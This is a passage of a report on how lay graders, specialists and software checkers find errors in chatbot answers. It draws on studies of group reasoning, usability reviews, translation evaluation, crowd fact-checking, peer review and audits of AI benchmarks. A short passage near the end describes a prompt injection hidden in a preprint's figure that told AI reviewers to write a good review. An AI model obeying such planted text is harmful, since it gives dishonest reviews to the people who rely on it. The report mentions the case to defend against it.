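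If the checkers are also lay people, they will keep a correct flag only if the person who raised it can convince them. *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) lists four conditions under which a group member can do this. The group must share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic. It must have enough information to solve the problem within that system. The members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it.

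When these conditions hold, a group can reach the right answer even if only one member has it, which psychologists call "truth wins". *The more the merrier?* explains that without these conditions, people who could not solve a problem may not recognise the solution either, and the majority may stay wrong.

The wrong daily total in the lithium answer meets all four conditions. The missing warning meets them if the grader who knows about the interaction attaches the NHS page, because otherwise the other graders have only her word for it. The false reassurance about the tremor and diarrhoea fails the third condition, because lay graders can't judge from the NHS page how urgent this patient's symptoms are.

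Actual groups are less reliable than the slogan suggests. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four, and sets of four people working alone, to work out a hidden rule. The groups found correct rules only about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, which suggests that one member with the right idea did not always persuade the others. They matched the best individual at rejecting rules that the evidence contradicted. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which groups answered questions that their members had already answered alone. When most members had started with the right answer, the group gave it 79% of the time, so it abandoned the majority's correct answer in about a fifth of cases.

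According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, studies of group problem-solving suggest that the strength of a member's argument predicts whether she wins over the majority, while her confidence, or merely stating the right answer, does not. Written proof may also help. *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996) reports that the effect of proof on whether four-person groups accepted a fact depended on how familiar the topic was and how many members already knew the fact. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that few researchers have directly observed problem-solving groups at work, so it is unclear how often the correct member actually demonstrates that her answer is right.

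In most grading jobs, the graders don't discuss the answers. Five people mark an answer on separate screens and the software counts their votes. If one of them is a pharmacist, she can't tell the others about the NHS page, and they outvote her four to one. A team can let her share what she knows by asking every grader to attach a reason and a source to each flag, and by showing both to the person who checks it. The team should also pay for the time this takes, or the fourth condition will fail.

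### Errors that the whole group misses

The formula also assumes that graders miss errors independently, meaning that a grader is just as likely to spot an error if the previous grader missed it. This is rarely true, because people who grew up in the same country and read the same news tend to know the same things, and some errors are harder for everybody to spot.

Suppose each grader finds 40% of the errors in a reference set. If every error is equally hard, five graders together will find 92%. But if each grader has an 80% chance of finding each error in one half of the set, and none of them can find the other half, one grader still finds 40% on average, while five find only 50%. If all five find the same 40%, the last four add nothing. For the same average detection rate, a group always finds fewer errors when difficulty varies, because extra graders mostly find the easy errors again and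 are still likely to miss the hard ones.

The pilot in the lithium example would not reveal this problem because only one grader marked each answer in each condition. Lay graders with a search engine found 10 of the 40 missing warnings. If their misses were independent, five such graders would together find about 76% of the missing warnings. But if those 10 all involved interactions most people have heard of, five graders might find little more than the same 10. To learn which is closer, a team should have several graders mark some of the same answers and count how many errors the second and third graders add.

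Graders who can see each other's work are even less independent. Grofman, Owen and Feld's mathematical analysis of majority voting included the probability that a voter follows an opinion leader, and graders on a platform can follow one another in the same way. Suppose one of five graders marks an answer first and the other four can see her marks. If each of them copies her half the time and otherwise looks for the error as before, the chance that anybody flags the error falls from 92% to 75%.

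Sometimes a crowd is nearly unanimous and wrong. In February 2021, Twitter marked as disputed a post claiming that the 2020 US presidential election had been rigged. Poynter (2021) reported that users of Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking experiment, overwhelmingly rated the same post as not misleading. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would only have made the wrong rating look more reliable.

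### Novices and specialists looking for design flaws

Some of the best data on pooled graders come from user interface research. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which individual evaluators found between 20% and 51% of the problems in a design, and their pooled findings covered more. *Finding usability problems through heuristic evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compares evaluators with different knowledge.

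His evaluators read a printed dialogue between a bank's automated telephone system and a customer who wanted to move $1,000 between two accounts. The customer typed in both accounts and the amount in cents, confirmed the transfer, and only then heard that she did not have access to the function. The dialogue contained 16 usability problems. The 31 computer science students with no usability training each found an average of 22% of them, the 19 usability specialists found 41%, and the 14 "double specialists", who also had experience with telephone systems, found 60%.

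Nielsen then put evaluators into random groups and counted a problem as found if at least one member had found it. The table compares his results with the formula's predictions from the average rates.

| Group | Formula | Nielsen's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 novices | 71% | 51% |
| 14 novices | 97% | just over 75% |
| 3 specialists | 79% | 74% |
| 5 specialists | 93% | 87% |
| 2 double specialists | 84% | 81% |
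| 3 double specialists | 94% | 90% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, and by far the most for novices. Some problems were much easier for novices to spot than others. About two thirds of the 31 novice students noticed that the error message came much too late, but only one saw anything wrong with a menu that read out "one for account information" instead of naming the service before the number. Applying the formula to each problem separately, using the novices' success rate for that problem, predicts that a group of five would find about 50% of the problems. Groups of five actually found 51%, so differences in difficulty explain nearly all of the formula's error for novices.

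The menu problem looks knowledge-limited. A caller hears the number before she knows whether she will want it, so she has to remember it, whereas someone looking at a screen can glance back. Only 11% of ordinary usability specialists noticed the problem, compared with 71% of double specialists, who also knew this kind of product. Two double specialists would have a 92% chance of finding it, while it would take about 70 novices to reach a 90% chance. Much of the double specialists' overall advantage came from five such problems, all specific to telephones or spoken dialogue.

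However, more than half of the novices found each of the three problems that Nielsen considered catastrophic. An error's severity is therefore a poor guide to who can see it. In the lithium answer, the most dangerous errors are the ones that lay graders miss.

In Nielsen's study, groups of three evaluators reviewing three designs on paper found 58% of the problems where something was missing, and between 77% and 84% of the other kinds. In working software, missing elements were slightly easier to find than other problems. Nielsen thinks this is probably because people using a working system get stuck when they need something that isn't there, while people reading a paper version turn the page. Asking graders to act on a chatbot's answer might likewise help them notice a missing step in a set of instructions. It would not help them notice the missing lithium warning, because a patient can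 take ibuprofen without having seen the warning.

The percentages are probably too high for all the evaluators, because the list of 16 problems came from Nielsen and the evaluators themselves and so leaves out any problem that they all missed. The study also did not count false alarms. A designer can easily ignore a bad suggestion, but a team grading medical answers has to check every flag.

### Machine translation moves from crowds to translators

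For nearly two decades, machine translation researchers have had people grade competing systems every year at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation. In 2006 the competitors did the rating. By 2020 the organisers used crowd workers for translations into English and a mix of researchers and translators for translations from English.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had new graders rate translations from the 2020 competition. Each text had ten versions, some of them by people. Crowd workers and professional translators each scored them from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error, up to five per segment (usually a sentence), and rated how serious it was.

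The crowd saw much smaller differences between translations than the professionals did. For English to German, the crowd's average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked both human translations at the top, but the crowd ranked one of them seventh out of ten, behind five machines. Freitag and colleagues also included a German version in which linguists had paraphrased a human translation as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third and the crowd fifth, which supports the suspicion that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

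More crowd workers would probably not have helped. German already had 276, and their scores were averaged over 1,418 segments, so chance should have had little effect on the ranking. If the workers shared a preference for literal wording, adding more of them would have made the scores more precise without removing the effect of that preference.

WMT's official scores agreed poorly with the professionals' error counts in the study, but this is weaker evidence that WMT's crowd ratings were unreliable than readers often assume. The official German scores can't show this, because they came from researchers and translators. The official Chinese scores did come from crowd workers, but they compared each translation with a human one in English instead of working from the Chinese. The comparison on the 0–6 scale is fairer, although each segment got three professional ratings and only one from the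 crowd.

WMT has since changed its methods several times. *Remedy* (2025) lists four kinds of human rating in use from 2022 to 2024, including detailed error marking by professional translators. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a quicker method, in which graders highlight errors as major or minor, then give an overall score. WMT used it in 2024 and in 2025, when it covered 14 language pairs, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). The methods are still changing, and *Pearmut* (2026) lists a forthcoming paper on the 2026 round with "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in its title.

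The graders' backgrounds are harder to establish. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes the people who marked errors for WMT in 2024 as professional translators, whereas *Remedy* classes the same method as crowdsourced. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) complain in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that evaluations often describe their graders as "experts" with little detail about their qualifications.

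Popov and colleagues had two new groups regrade a sample of the 2024 English-to-Russian translations. One group was in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English and did not need a degree or experience in translation. The other was 13 professional translators, who had no time pressure and used a more detailed marking scheme.

| Graders | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Major errors |
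|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2024 | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

Using the same method, the in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the WMT graders. Popov and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing the right annotators may matter more than the method. But the in-house evaluators also spent more than four times as long on each segment, and effort alone might account for much of the difference.

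The professional translators took even longer than the in-house evaluators but marked hardly any more major errors. The extra errors they marked were mostly minor. Perhaps anyone fluent in both languages can find most of the serious errors in two and a half minutes, and a translator's training mainly helps with the subtle ones. This is only a guess, because the two groups graded severity on different scales and may have marked different errors. Without a reference set, we also can't tell how many of the marks were false alarms. Giving the professionals 34 seconds, or the in-house evaluators six minutes, would have separated the effect of knowledge from the effect of time.

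The extra care made the grades more useful for comparing systems. On overall scores, the WMT grades for the sample did not distinguish seven of the eight competitors, one of them human, from each other. The in-house evaluators' grades split the eight into six distinguishable groups, and the professionals' grades split them into seven.

Careful graders are hard to find, though. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) reports that 24 people were recruited to mark errors for a study of company translations, and only two finished.

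### Two studies of crowd fact-checking

In 2021, two research teams tested whether ordinary Americans could replace professional fact-checkers and reached different conclusions. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues showed 1,128 people from Mechanical Turk the headlines and opening sentences of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each person rated 20 articles, spending an average of 36 seconds on each. Three fact-checkers researched the same articles in full.

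The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When eight lay people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, were told who had published each article, their average rating correlated with the average fact-checker rating at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among fact-checkers. Ratings from around ten people cost about 90 cents per article.

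This benchmark slightly favors the crowd. The figure of 0.62 measures agreement between individual fact-checkers, while the crowd was compared with the average of three, which is less noisy and so easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the others at 0.62, and all their ratings were equally spread out, her ratings would correlate with the average of the three at about 0.72. By that standard, the crowd of 22 came close to matching a professional but did not beat one.

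In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. A simple vote of the crowd matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Restricting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised agreement only to 64%. The best machine-learning models, which combined the votes in more complicated ways, reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for professional fact-checkers on the same articles.

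Godel and colleagues discussed the disagreement in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021) and identified three main differences in design:

- **Articles.** Their stories all came from low-quality sources known to publish false news, while Facebook's selection also included mainstream ones. In unpublished work, they had found that ordinary people judge mainstream news considerably better.
- **Timing.** Their graders saw each story within three days, often before any fact-checking organisation had looked at it. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old.
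- **Length.** Their graders received the full article and not just the headline and opening.

The choice of articles seems the most likely explanation, since it changes how hard the task is for everyone. Allen and colleagues found a similar effect in their own data. A crowd of 26 told true articles from the rest with 83% accuracy when the three fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% when they disagreed. Allen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not audit how Facebook chose the articles, and that it might have supplied easy ones. Timing is a less convincing explanation, because in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching online misled people about as much months after publication as it did at first.

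The studies also combined judgments differently, and the difference resembles the one between majority votes and single flags. Allen and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale, whereas the simple crowds in the study by Godel and colleagues voted for a category. Suppose 40% of graders doubt each false article and 10% doubt each true one. The average ratings will separate the false articles from the true ones perfectly, but a majority vote will pass them all. This may explain part of the gap between the studies. The better results from machine learning are consistent with this, although most of the models that Godel and colleagues tried did no better than a vote.

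*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed later research and reached an optimistic conclusion. Three of its four authors had also worked on the 2021 study that favoured crowds, so the review is not an independent assessment of the dispute.

We can't learn much from either study about whether a crowd would notice the missing lithium warning. Most adults know something about politics and can often tell when a headline sounds wrong, so averaging their ratings combines a little evidence from each person. Hardly any of them know which painkillers affect lithium, so averaging their ratings would mostly measure how trustworthy the answer sounds.

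## Errors that specialists miss

A pharmacist who reads the lithium answer will probably notice the missing warning about ibuprofen. She may well overlook the wrong daily total, even though she can multiply 400 by three, because she has many answers to read and is looking more for dangerous advice than for arithmetic mistakes. Her training lets her see knowledge-limited errors, but finding effort-limited errors takes her as much time and attention as it takes anyone else. Evidence about how much specialists miss comes mainly from scientific journals and AI benchmarks.

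### Planted errors in medical papers

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested how well peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, detect errors. Two later articles, *Keep calm and carry on* and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, describe the study. The researchers took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors. They invited 607 reviewers, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, a reviewer reported between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. Physicians caught a similar share of planted omissions, a quarter to a third, in one of the studies of medical text described earlier.

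Haste doesn't obviously explain the result. The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers a training trial at the same journal in which reviewers spent nearly two hours on each manuscript. But in that time they had to read the paper, judge whether it deserved publication and write a report. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws can already recommend rejection and may not list the rest, so the study probably understates how many errors the reviewers noticed.

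Some reviewers may also have lacked the relevant knowledge. A heart specialist, for example, can know little about how to randomise patients. If missing knowledge was the problem, training should help, but the systematic review pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, feedback and mentoring had no effect on the quality of their reports. This is weak evidence against a knowledge gap, because the results varied a lot between trials and specialist knowledge takes years to build, far longer than a workshop.

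Credentials don't identify the careful reviewers either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) followed 306 reviewers for a specialty journal, whose editors rated 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict the ratings. Because all 306 were experienced, the study doesn't show that novices would do as well. An editor's rating is also not a count of errors found. Still, a team hiring specialist graders can't assume that the most senior candidate will find the most errors. According to *Peer Review*, Callaham and Tercier advised journals to rate reviews routinely.

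Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. These deficiencies are missing information, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Someone with a list of the required items could find many of them without knowing much about the disease. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, one trial suggested, though not conclusively, that an extra review based on reporting guidelines improves papers slightly.

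### Faults in expert-written benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, with reference answers or tests, that developers use to score models. When specialists write and review the questions, a wrong reference answer is an error that all of them missed. Several groups have recently rechecked well-known benchmarks.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) worked with the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI to put together *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* and Ríos (2025) report that the research organisation FutureHouse compared HLE's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole set.

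Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the mathematics problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrections made to them in June 2026. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions from their own subfields, including questions from CMT-Benchmark, a set on condensed matter theory. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can add features to real software, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's public tasks.

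| Items | Faults | How the auditors found them |
|---|---|---|
| 321 HLE questions in chemistry and biology | Literature contradicts about 30% of answers; about 20% are debatable | AI agent that searches the literature, plus specialists |
| All 2,500 HLE questions | 46% repaired, 28% still uncertain | Specialists, with models' answers as a cross-check |
| 350 FrontierMath problems | 42% (135 corrected, 12 removed) | AI-assisted review, then human review |
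| 50 CMT-Benchmark questions | 60% (29 repaired, 1 removed) | Physicists matched to subfields |
| 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 27% by one count, 34% by another | Automated filter, then AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task |

The percentages aren't comparable because the auditors used different standards. A repair in CMT-Benchmark might only state a convention most physicists would have assumed, while a contradicted HLE answer is wrong.

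Ríos reports that the HLE reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind each answer, and according to The Decoder they did not have to check its accuracy in full. Nobody had a second group repeat the review with more time, so we can't tell how much of the problem the time limit caused.

Another cause was how the organisers selected questions. They kept a question only if leading models' answers failed to match the reference answer, so a question with a wrong reference answer could pass because the models had answered it correctly. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The organisers then keep about 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before any reviewer looks at them. A quick check that would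 be adequate for ordinary questions is much less adequate for these.

SWE-Bench Pro is weaker evidence that specialists overlook errors, because some of its faults may never have had a specialist reader. Software collected its tasks from the history of code changes in existing projects, where programmers had written the tests to check one particular change. Its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, provides better evidence. OpenAI released it in 2024 after trying to remove faulty tasks from an earlier set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's examination of the 27.6% of tasks in the Verified set that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro as well.

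### Slips, gaps and faults that take both knowledge and time

The auditors' categories don't divide neatly into slips and errors of knowledge, but some of the faults clearly took no specialist to find. In one physics problem, a model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. School algebra shows that these are equal, but the marking software gave the model no credit. Zhai and colleagues list 19 kinds of fault. A careful lay reader could sometimes catch notation errors and answers that supply only part of what the question asks for, but couldn't catch questions that later theoretical results have invalidated.

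Epoch AI lists its corrections without sorting them by kind. Most of FutureHouse's contradicted answers were probably knowledge-limited errors, since a reader has to understand a chemistry paper to see that it contradicts an answer, but it may be possible to demonstrate many of them to someone who has the right passage. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found tests that demand details the instructions never mention, instructions that leave out requirements, instructions that mislead, and tests that let incomplete work pass. A lay grader can't read the tests, but an engineer can find the first three kinds of flaw by patiently comparing the tests with the instructions.

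Many of the errors that specialists miss therefore take both knowledge and time to find. More time doesn't help a lay grader find such an error, but it slowly raises a specialist's chance of finding it. The pilot described earlier would not show this because it tested specialists only at fifteen minutes. To learn how long its specialists need, a team would need to test them at several time limits too.

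The clearest example comes from *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), which collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. Contributors first entered a question and its answer, and later had to write out a full solution. The organisers required the solution only to make contributors think the problem through. In several cases, writing it out exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. The contributors hadn't learned any new mathematics between the two steps, so the extra effort must have exposed the mistakes.

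Specialists can also miss a slip because they tend to read what the author meant. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an attempt to translate 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal into a language that a computer can check. In seven of the papers, the theorem as printed was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A mathematician who knows the field might supply the assumption without noticing that it's missing. The researchers made slips too. After translating and reviewing all 50 statements by hand, they used language models to look for errors and found mistakes in 11 of their translations.

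Language models helped find many of the faults in these audits. A model can work through every line of every problem, including the dull ones, and has some specialist knowledge. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrections after human review covered 42%. In Leipzig, a similar review flagged 16 possible issues, after which the authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. But the review missed errors in four more answers, which the authors later corrected while testing models on the questions.

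Several of the audits started with tasks that models had failed. This is an efficient way to find wrong reference answers, but it misses errors that the model shares and tests so weak that bad work passes. For 9.4% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so the true share of broken tasks is higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30% unless the filter caught nearly all of them.

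### Mistake or difference of opinion

When two specialists disagree about an answer, they may have different standards, or one of them may have made a mistake. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack studied this in lawsuits, where reviewers often disagree about whether a document falls within the other side's request. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012), they concluded that human error explained most of the disagreement they studied. That may not hold for medicine or mathematics, where some questions have no settled answer. FutureHouse's auditors put about a fifth of the HLE answers they checked in a "nuanced" category, in which the verdict could depend on interpretation.

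A team can find out by returning the disputed answers to the graders:

1. Two specialists grade each answer separately and write a reason for every error they mark, with a source if there is one.
2. The team returns each disputed answer to both of them and asks them to check the passage again, without showing either one the other's reason.
3. If they still disagree, the team shows them both reasons, without names, and asks for a final verdict.
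4. The team counts how many graders change their minds at each step, and why.

A grader who changes her mind on a second reading probably made a slip the first time. Exchanging reasons then separates gaps in knowledge from differences of opinion, as in the earlier dispute over how cautious a chatbot should be. But two graders who still disagree may both lack a fact that would settle the question.

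The team should also return some answers whose verdict is well established, each with a false argument against it, to measure how often graders give way, as with the false corrections in the pilot. There is a small sign that the authors in Leipzig were not merely deferring. Of the four answers they corrected during the later tests, they changed three to GPT-5.5 Pro's answer and one to something else.

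Suppose two pharmacists disagree about 100 of 1,000 answers. They resolve 45 of the disagreements on a second reading and 35 more after seeing each other's reasons, which leaves 20. In a test with false arguments, each pharmacist switches answers 10% of the time. If they switch independently at that rate, about 18% of real differences of opinion will end in agreement because only one pharmacist switches. The 20 remaining disagreements therefore suggest that there were about 24 real differences at the start (20 ÷ 0.82). The other 76 were mistakes, assuming the pharmacists settled every mistake once they had seen each other's reasons.

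The team should then correct the mistakes and report the differences of opinion separately. If the pharmacists agree that 80 of the 1,000 answers contain an error but disagree about 20 others, the error rate is between 8% and 10%, depending on whose standard the team adopts. Zhai and colleagues similarly kept 689 unresolved HLE questions in a separate group, labeling each with the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

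Graders need to form their first verdict alone, or their disagreements may never appear. OpenAI had its engineers judge each task from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements for further review. But only a reference set can reveal an error that both graders missed.

### Setting up the specialists' work

The time specialists get for each answer should depend on how their sensitivity rises with time. Checking all 2,500 HLE questions takes about 208 hours at five minutes each and 1,250 hours at half an hour each. If 1,250 hours is too expensive and the team only needs to estimate an error rate, it should check fewer questions for longer. In 200 hours, specialists can check 2,400 answers for five minutes each or 400 answers for half an hour each. A random sample of 400 estimates the rate of detected errors to within about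 5 percentage points. The larger sample is more precise, but if specialists find only 30% of the errors in five minutes, the estimate will be about 30% of the true rate, however many answers they check. To catch every dangerous answer before someone acts on it, the team has to pay for the longer check on every answer.

Specialists shouldn't spend their time checking sums and citations or looking for contradictions. Lay graders, with some help from software, can do this first and mark the errors before the specialist sees the answer. The marks should cover only what the lay graders checked, so that the specialist doesn't assume an unmarked sentence has been approved.

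If the same person has to do both jobs, she should do them in separate passes. In the pass for slips, she goes through the answer line by line, redoing each calculation and opening each citation. In the pass for substance, she should write down what a good answer would contain before she reads the chatbot's, so that she has something to compare it with. For the patient on lithium, a pharmacist might write "interaction with ibuprofen; possible toxicity; get help urgently". Ansari and colleagues' physicists did something similar when they didn't have the official solutions for one benchmark and derived the answers independently. This takes longer than reading someone else's reasoning and agreeing with it, so the time budget has to allow for it.

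The team should also keep testing its specialists by planting errors of both kinds in their ordinary work, and should tell them in advance. It should again score the two kinds separately. If a pharmacist finds only 20 of 40 missing warnings, the team should give her more time per answer and retest her before concluding that she doesn't know the subject.

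## Removing mechanically detectable errors before people grade

Software can do much of the checking that would waste a specialist's time. A mechanical checker finds errors by recomputing, looking things up, running tests or applying formal rules. It checks the thousandth answer the same way as the first, and running it on every answer usually costs little. But each checker finds only the kinds of error it was built to find, and most raise some false alarms.

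### Recomputing numbers

To catch the wrong daily total in the lithium answer, a program picks out the dose, the number of doses a day and the stated total. It multiplies 400 mg by three and compares the result, 1,200 mg, with the stated 1,000 mg. It can also convert units, so it accepts 1.2 g as the total and flags 1.2 mg. The multiplication is reliable, but the program can misread the text. If the answer mentions that two tablets make 800 mg, the program may take that for the daily total and wrongly flag an error. It also doesn't check whether the inputs are right. An answer that recommends 400 mg four times a day, 1,600 mg in total, passes the check even though this is more than the NHS advises.

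Chatbots also quote statistics from research, and some of these include enough information for a program to check them. Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp wrote statcheck, which recomputes p-values in psychology papers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Suppose an answer reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". In an ordinary two-sided test, a statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .036, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though the program can't identify which. A one-sided test would give .018, so a program that overlooks one-sided tests will flag some correct results. Statcheck also requires the standard format of psychology journals, so it skips most statistics in looser prose.

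The GRIM test, by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks averages of whole numbers. If 25 patients each rate their pain with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so it can be 3.48 but not 3.47. Only 25 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur, so the test catches 75% of averages whose decimals are wrong at random. For *n* patients the share is 1 − *n*/100, which falls to 40% for 60 patients and to zero for 100 or more. The test wrongly flags an average of 3.47 if only 19 of the 25 patients answered the question and the AI output omits this, because 66 ÷ 19 rounds to 3.47.

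Neither test can detect an unsuitable analysis, or invented data whose numbers fit together.

### Looking up citations

A program can search a database for each cited article and flag any it doesn't find. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited an article that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The auditors used AI to separate fabrications from differences in formatting, such as informally abbreviated titles.

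These figures show how common invented references are, not how accurate the audit was. Because so few papers contain them, a checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of sound papers would flag almost three sound papers for every paper with an invented reference. That ratio would be lower for output from a chatbot that invents references more often.

The program has to check each reference's title, authors and journal together. Retraction Watch covers an editorial in an education journal with 31 references, at least nine of which listed nonexistent articles, incorrect journals or inaccurate author names. Some attributed articles to real scholars who hadn't written them. A program that checked only whether the author existed would have accepted those references.

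A real source may also fail to support the claim. The false correction in the pilot cited the MHRA document as forbidding ibuprofen with lithium. A look-up would find the document and pass the citation. Catching the error requires reading the passage and comparing it with the claim. A language model can do this, but it then has to judge meaning, and it can accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one.

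### Searching for evidence

Search-based checkers extend this to claims without citations. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced one called SAFE. A language model splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each to make sense alone. It then discards facts irrelevant to the question, checks the rest with Google searches, and labels each as supported or not supported.

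Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those of crowd workers, then rechecked a sample of the disagreements and mostly sided with SAFE. This suggests that SAFE can replace a crowd doing the same job, but the comparison doesn't measure SAFE's sensitivity, because the recheck left out any false claims that both SAFE and the crowd accepted. SAFE can also label a true but obscure fact "not supported" because its searches found nothing about it.

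In 2025, FutureHouse checked *Humanity's Last Exam* with an AI agent that worked in a similar way but searched the scientific literature. Better searching won't settle the answers that FutureHouse's specialists considered debatable.

Like lay graders, search-based checkers have trouble with omissions. If an answer leaves out a lithium warning, SAFE has no claim to search for. A different program could catch the omission with the drug-by-drug look-up suggested earlier for lay graders. Programs can therefore detect some knowledge-limited errors, but only if specialists have already put the relevant knowledge in a table.

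Checkers that rely on a language model may also follow instructions hidden in the text. Retraction Watch reports that Brown, co-author of the GRIM test, found a line in a preprint's figure that told AI reviewers to write a good review. The type was tiny and the same colour as the graph. A team should strip out invisible text before running such a checker.

### Running code and checking proofs

A software test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can catch mistakes that a reader would overlook, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to test. It can also reject good code. Some SWE-Bench Pro tests, for example, require details missing from the instructions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes such mismatches to the long discussions among programmers that often lead to a code change.

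Proof assistants are the strictest checkers. Mathematicians write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them. The team must also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

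Formal checking can find errors that specialists have missed for years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, into formal code. All the errors were minor and correctable. Finding them by hand would have taken both specialist knowledge and a lot of time.

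If Lean rejects a translated proof, however, the error may be in the translation, so a rejection is only a reason to look more closely.

### From findings to a grade

Before using any of these checkers, the team should run them on the pilot's reference set. With 40 invented citations and 40 answers without errors, it can measure the look-up program's sensitivity and specificity as it would measure a person's. The work then runs in this order:

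1. Save the original answer and run the checkers on it.
2. Log each finding with the passage, the name of the checker and the reason for the flag.
3. Send uncertain findings to a person, who confirms or rejects them.
4. Count every confirmed error against the answer's score.
5. Give the graders either the original with the confirmed errors marked or a corrected copy.

If a program flags a sum that doesn't add up, and it clearly read the right numbers, the error is usually certain. A title that nearly matches a real article is only a possible error, as is a claim for which a search found no support.

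Marking errors saves graders from searching for them again, but it may also affect how they judge everything else, as irrelevance did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Giving graders a corrected copy avoids this. The corrections should change as little as possible, though some errors have no obvious correction. For example, the team can replace 1,000 mg with 1,200 mg, but it can't replace an invented article with a real one, because there may be no article that supports the claim. It should instead remove the citation and note that the claim has no source.

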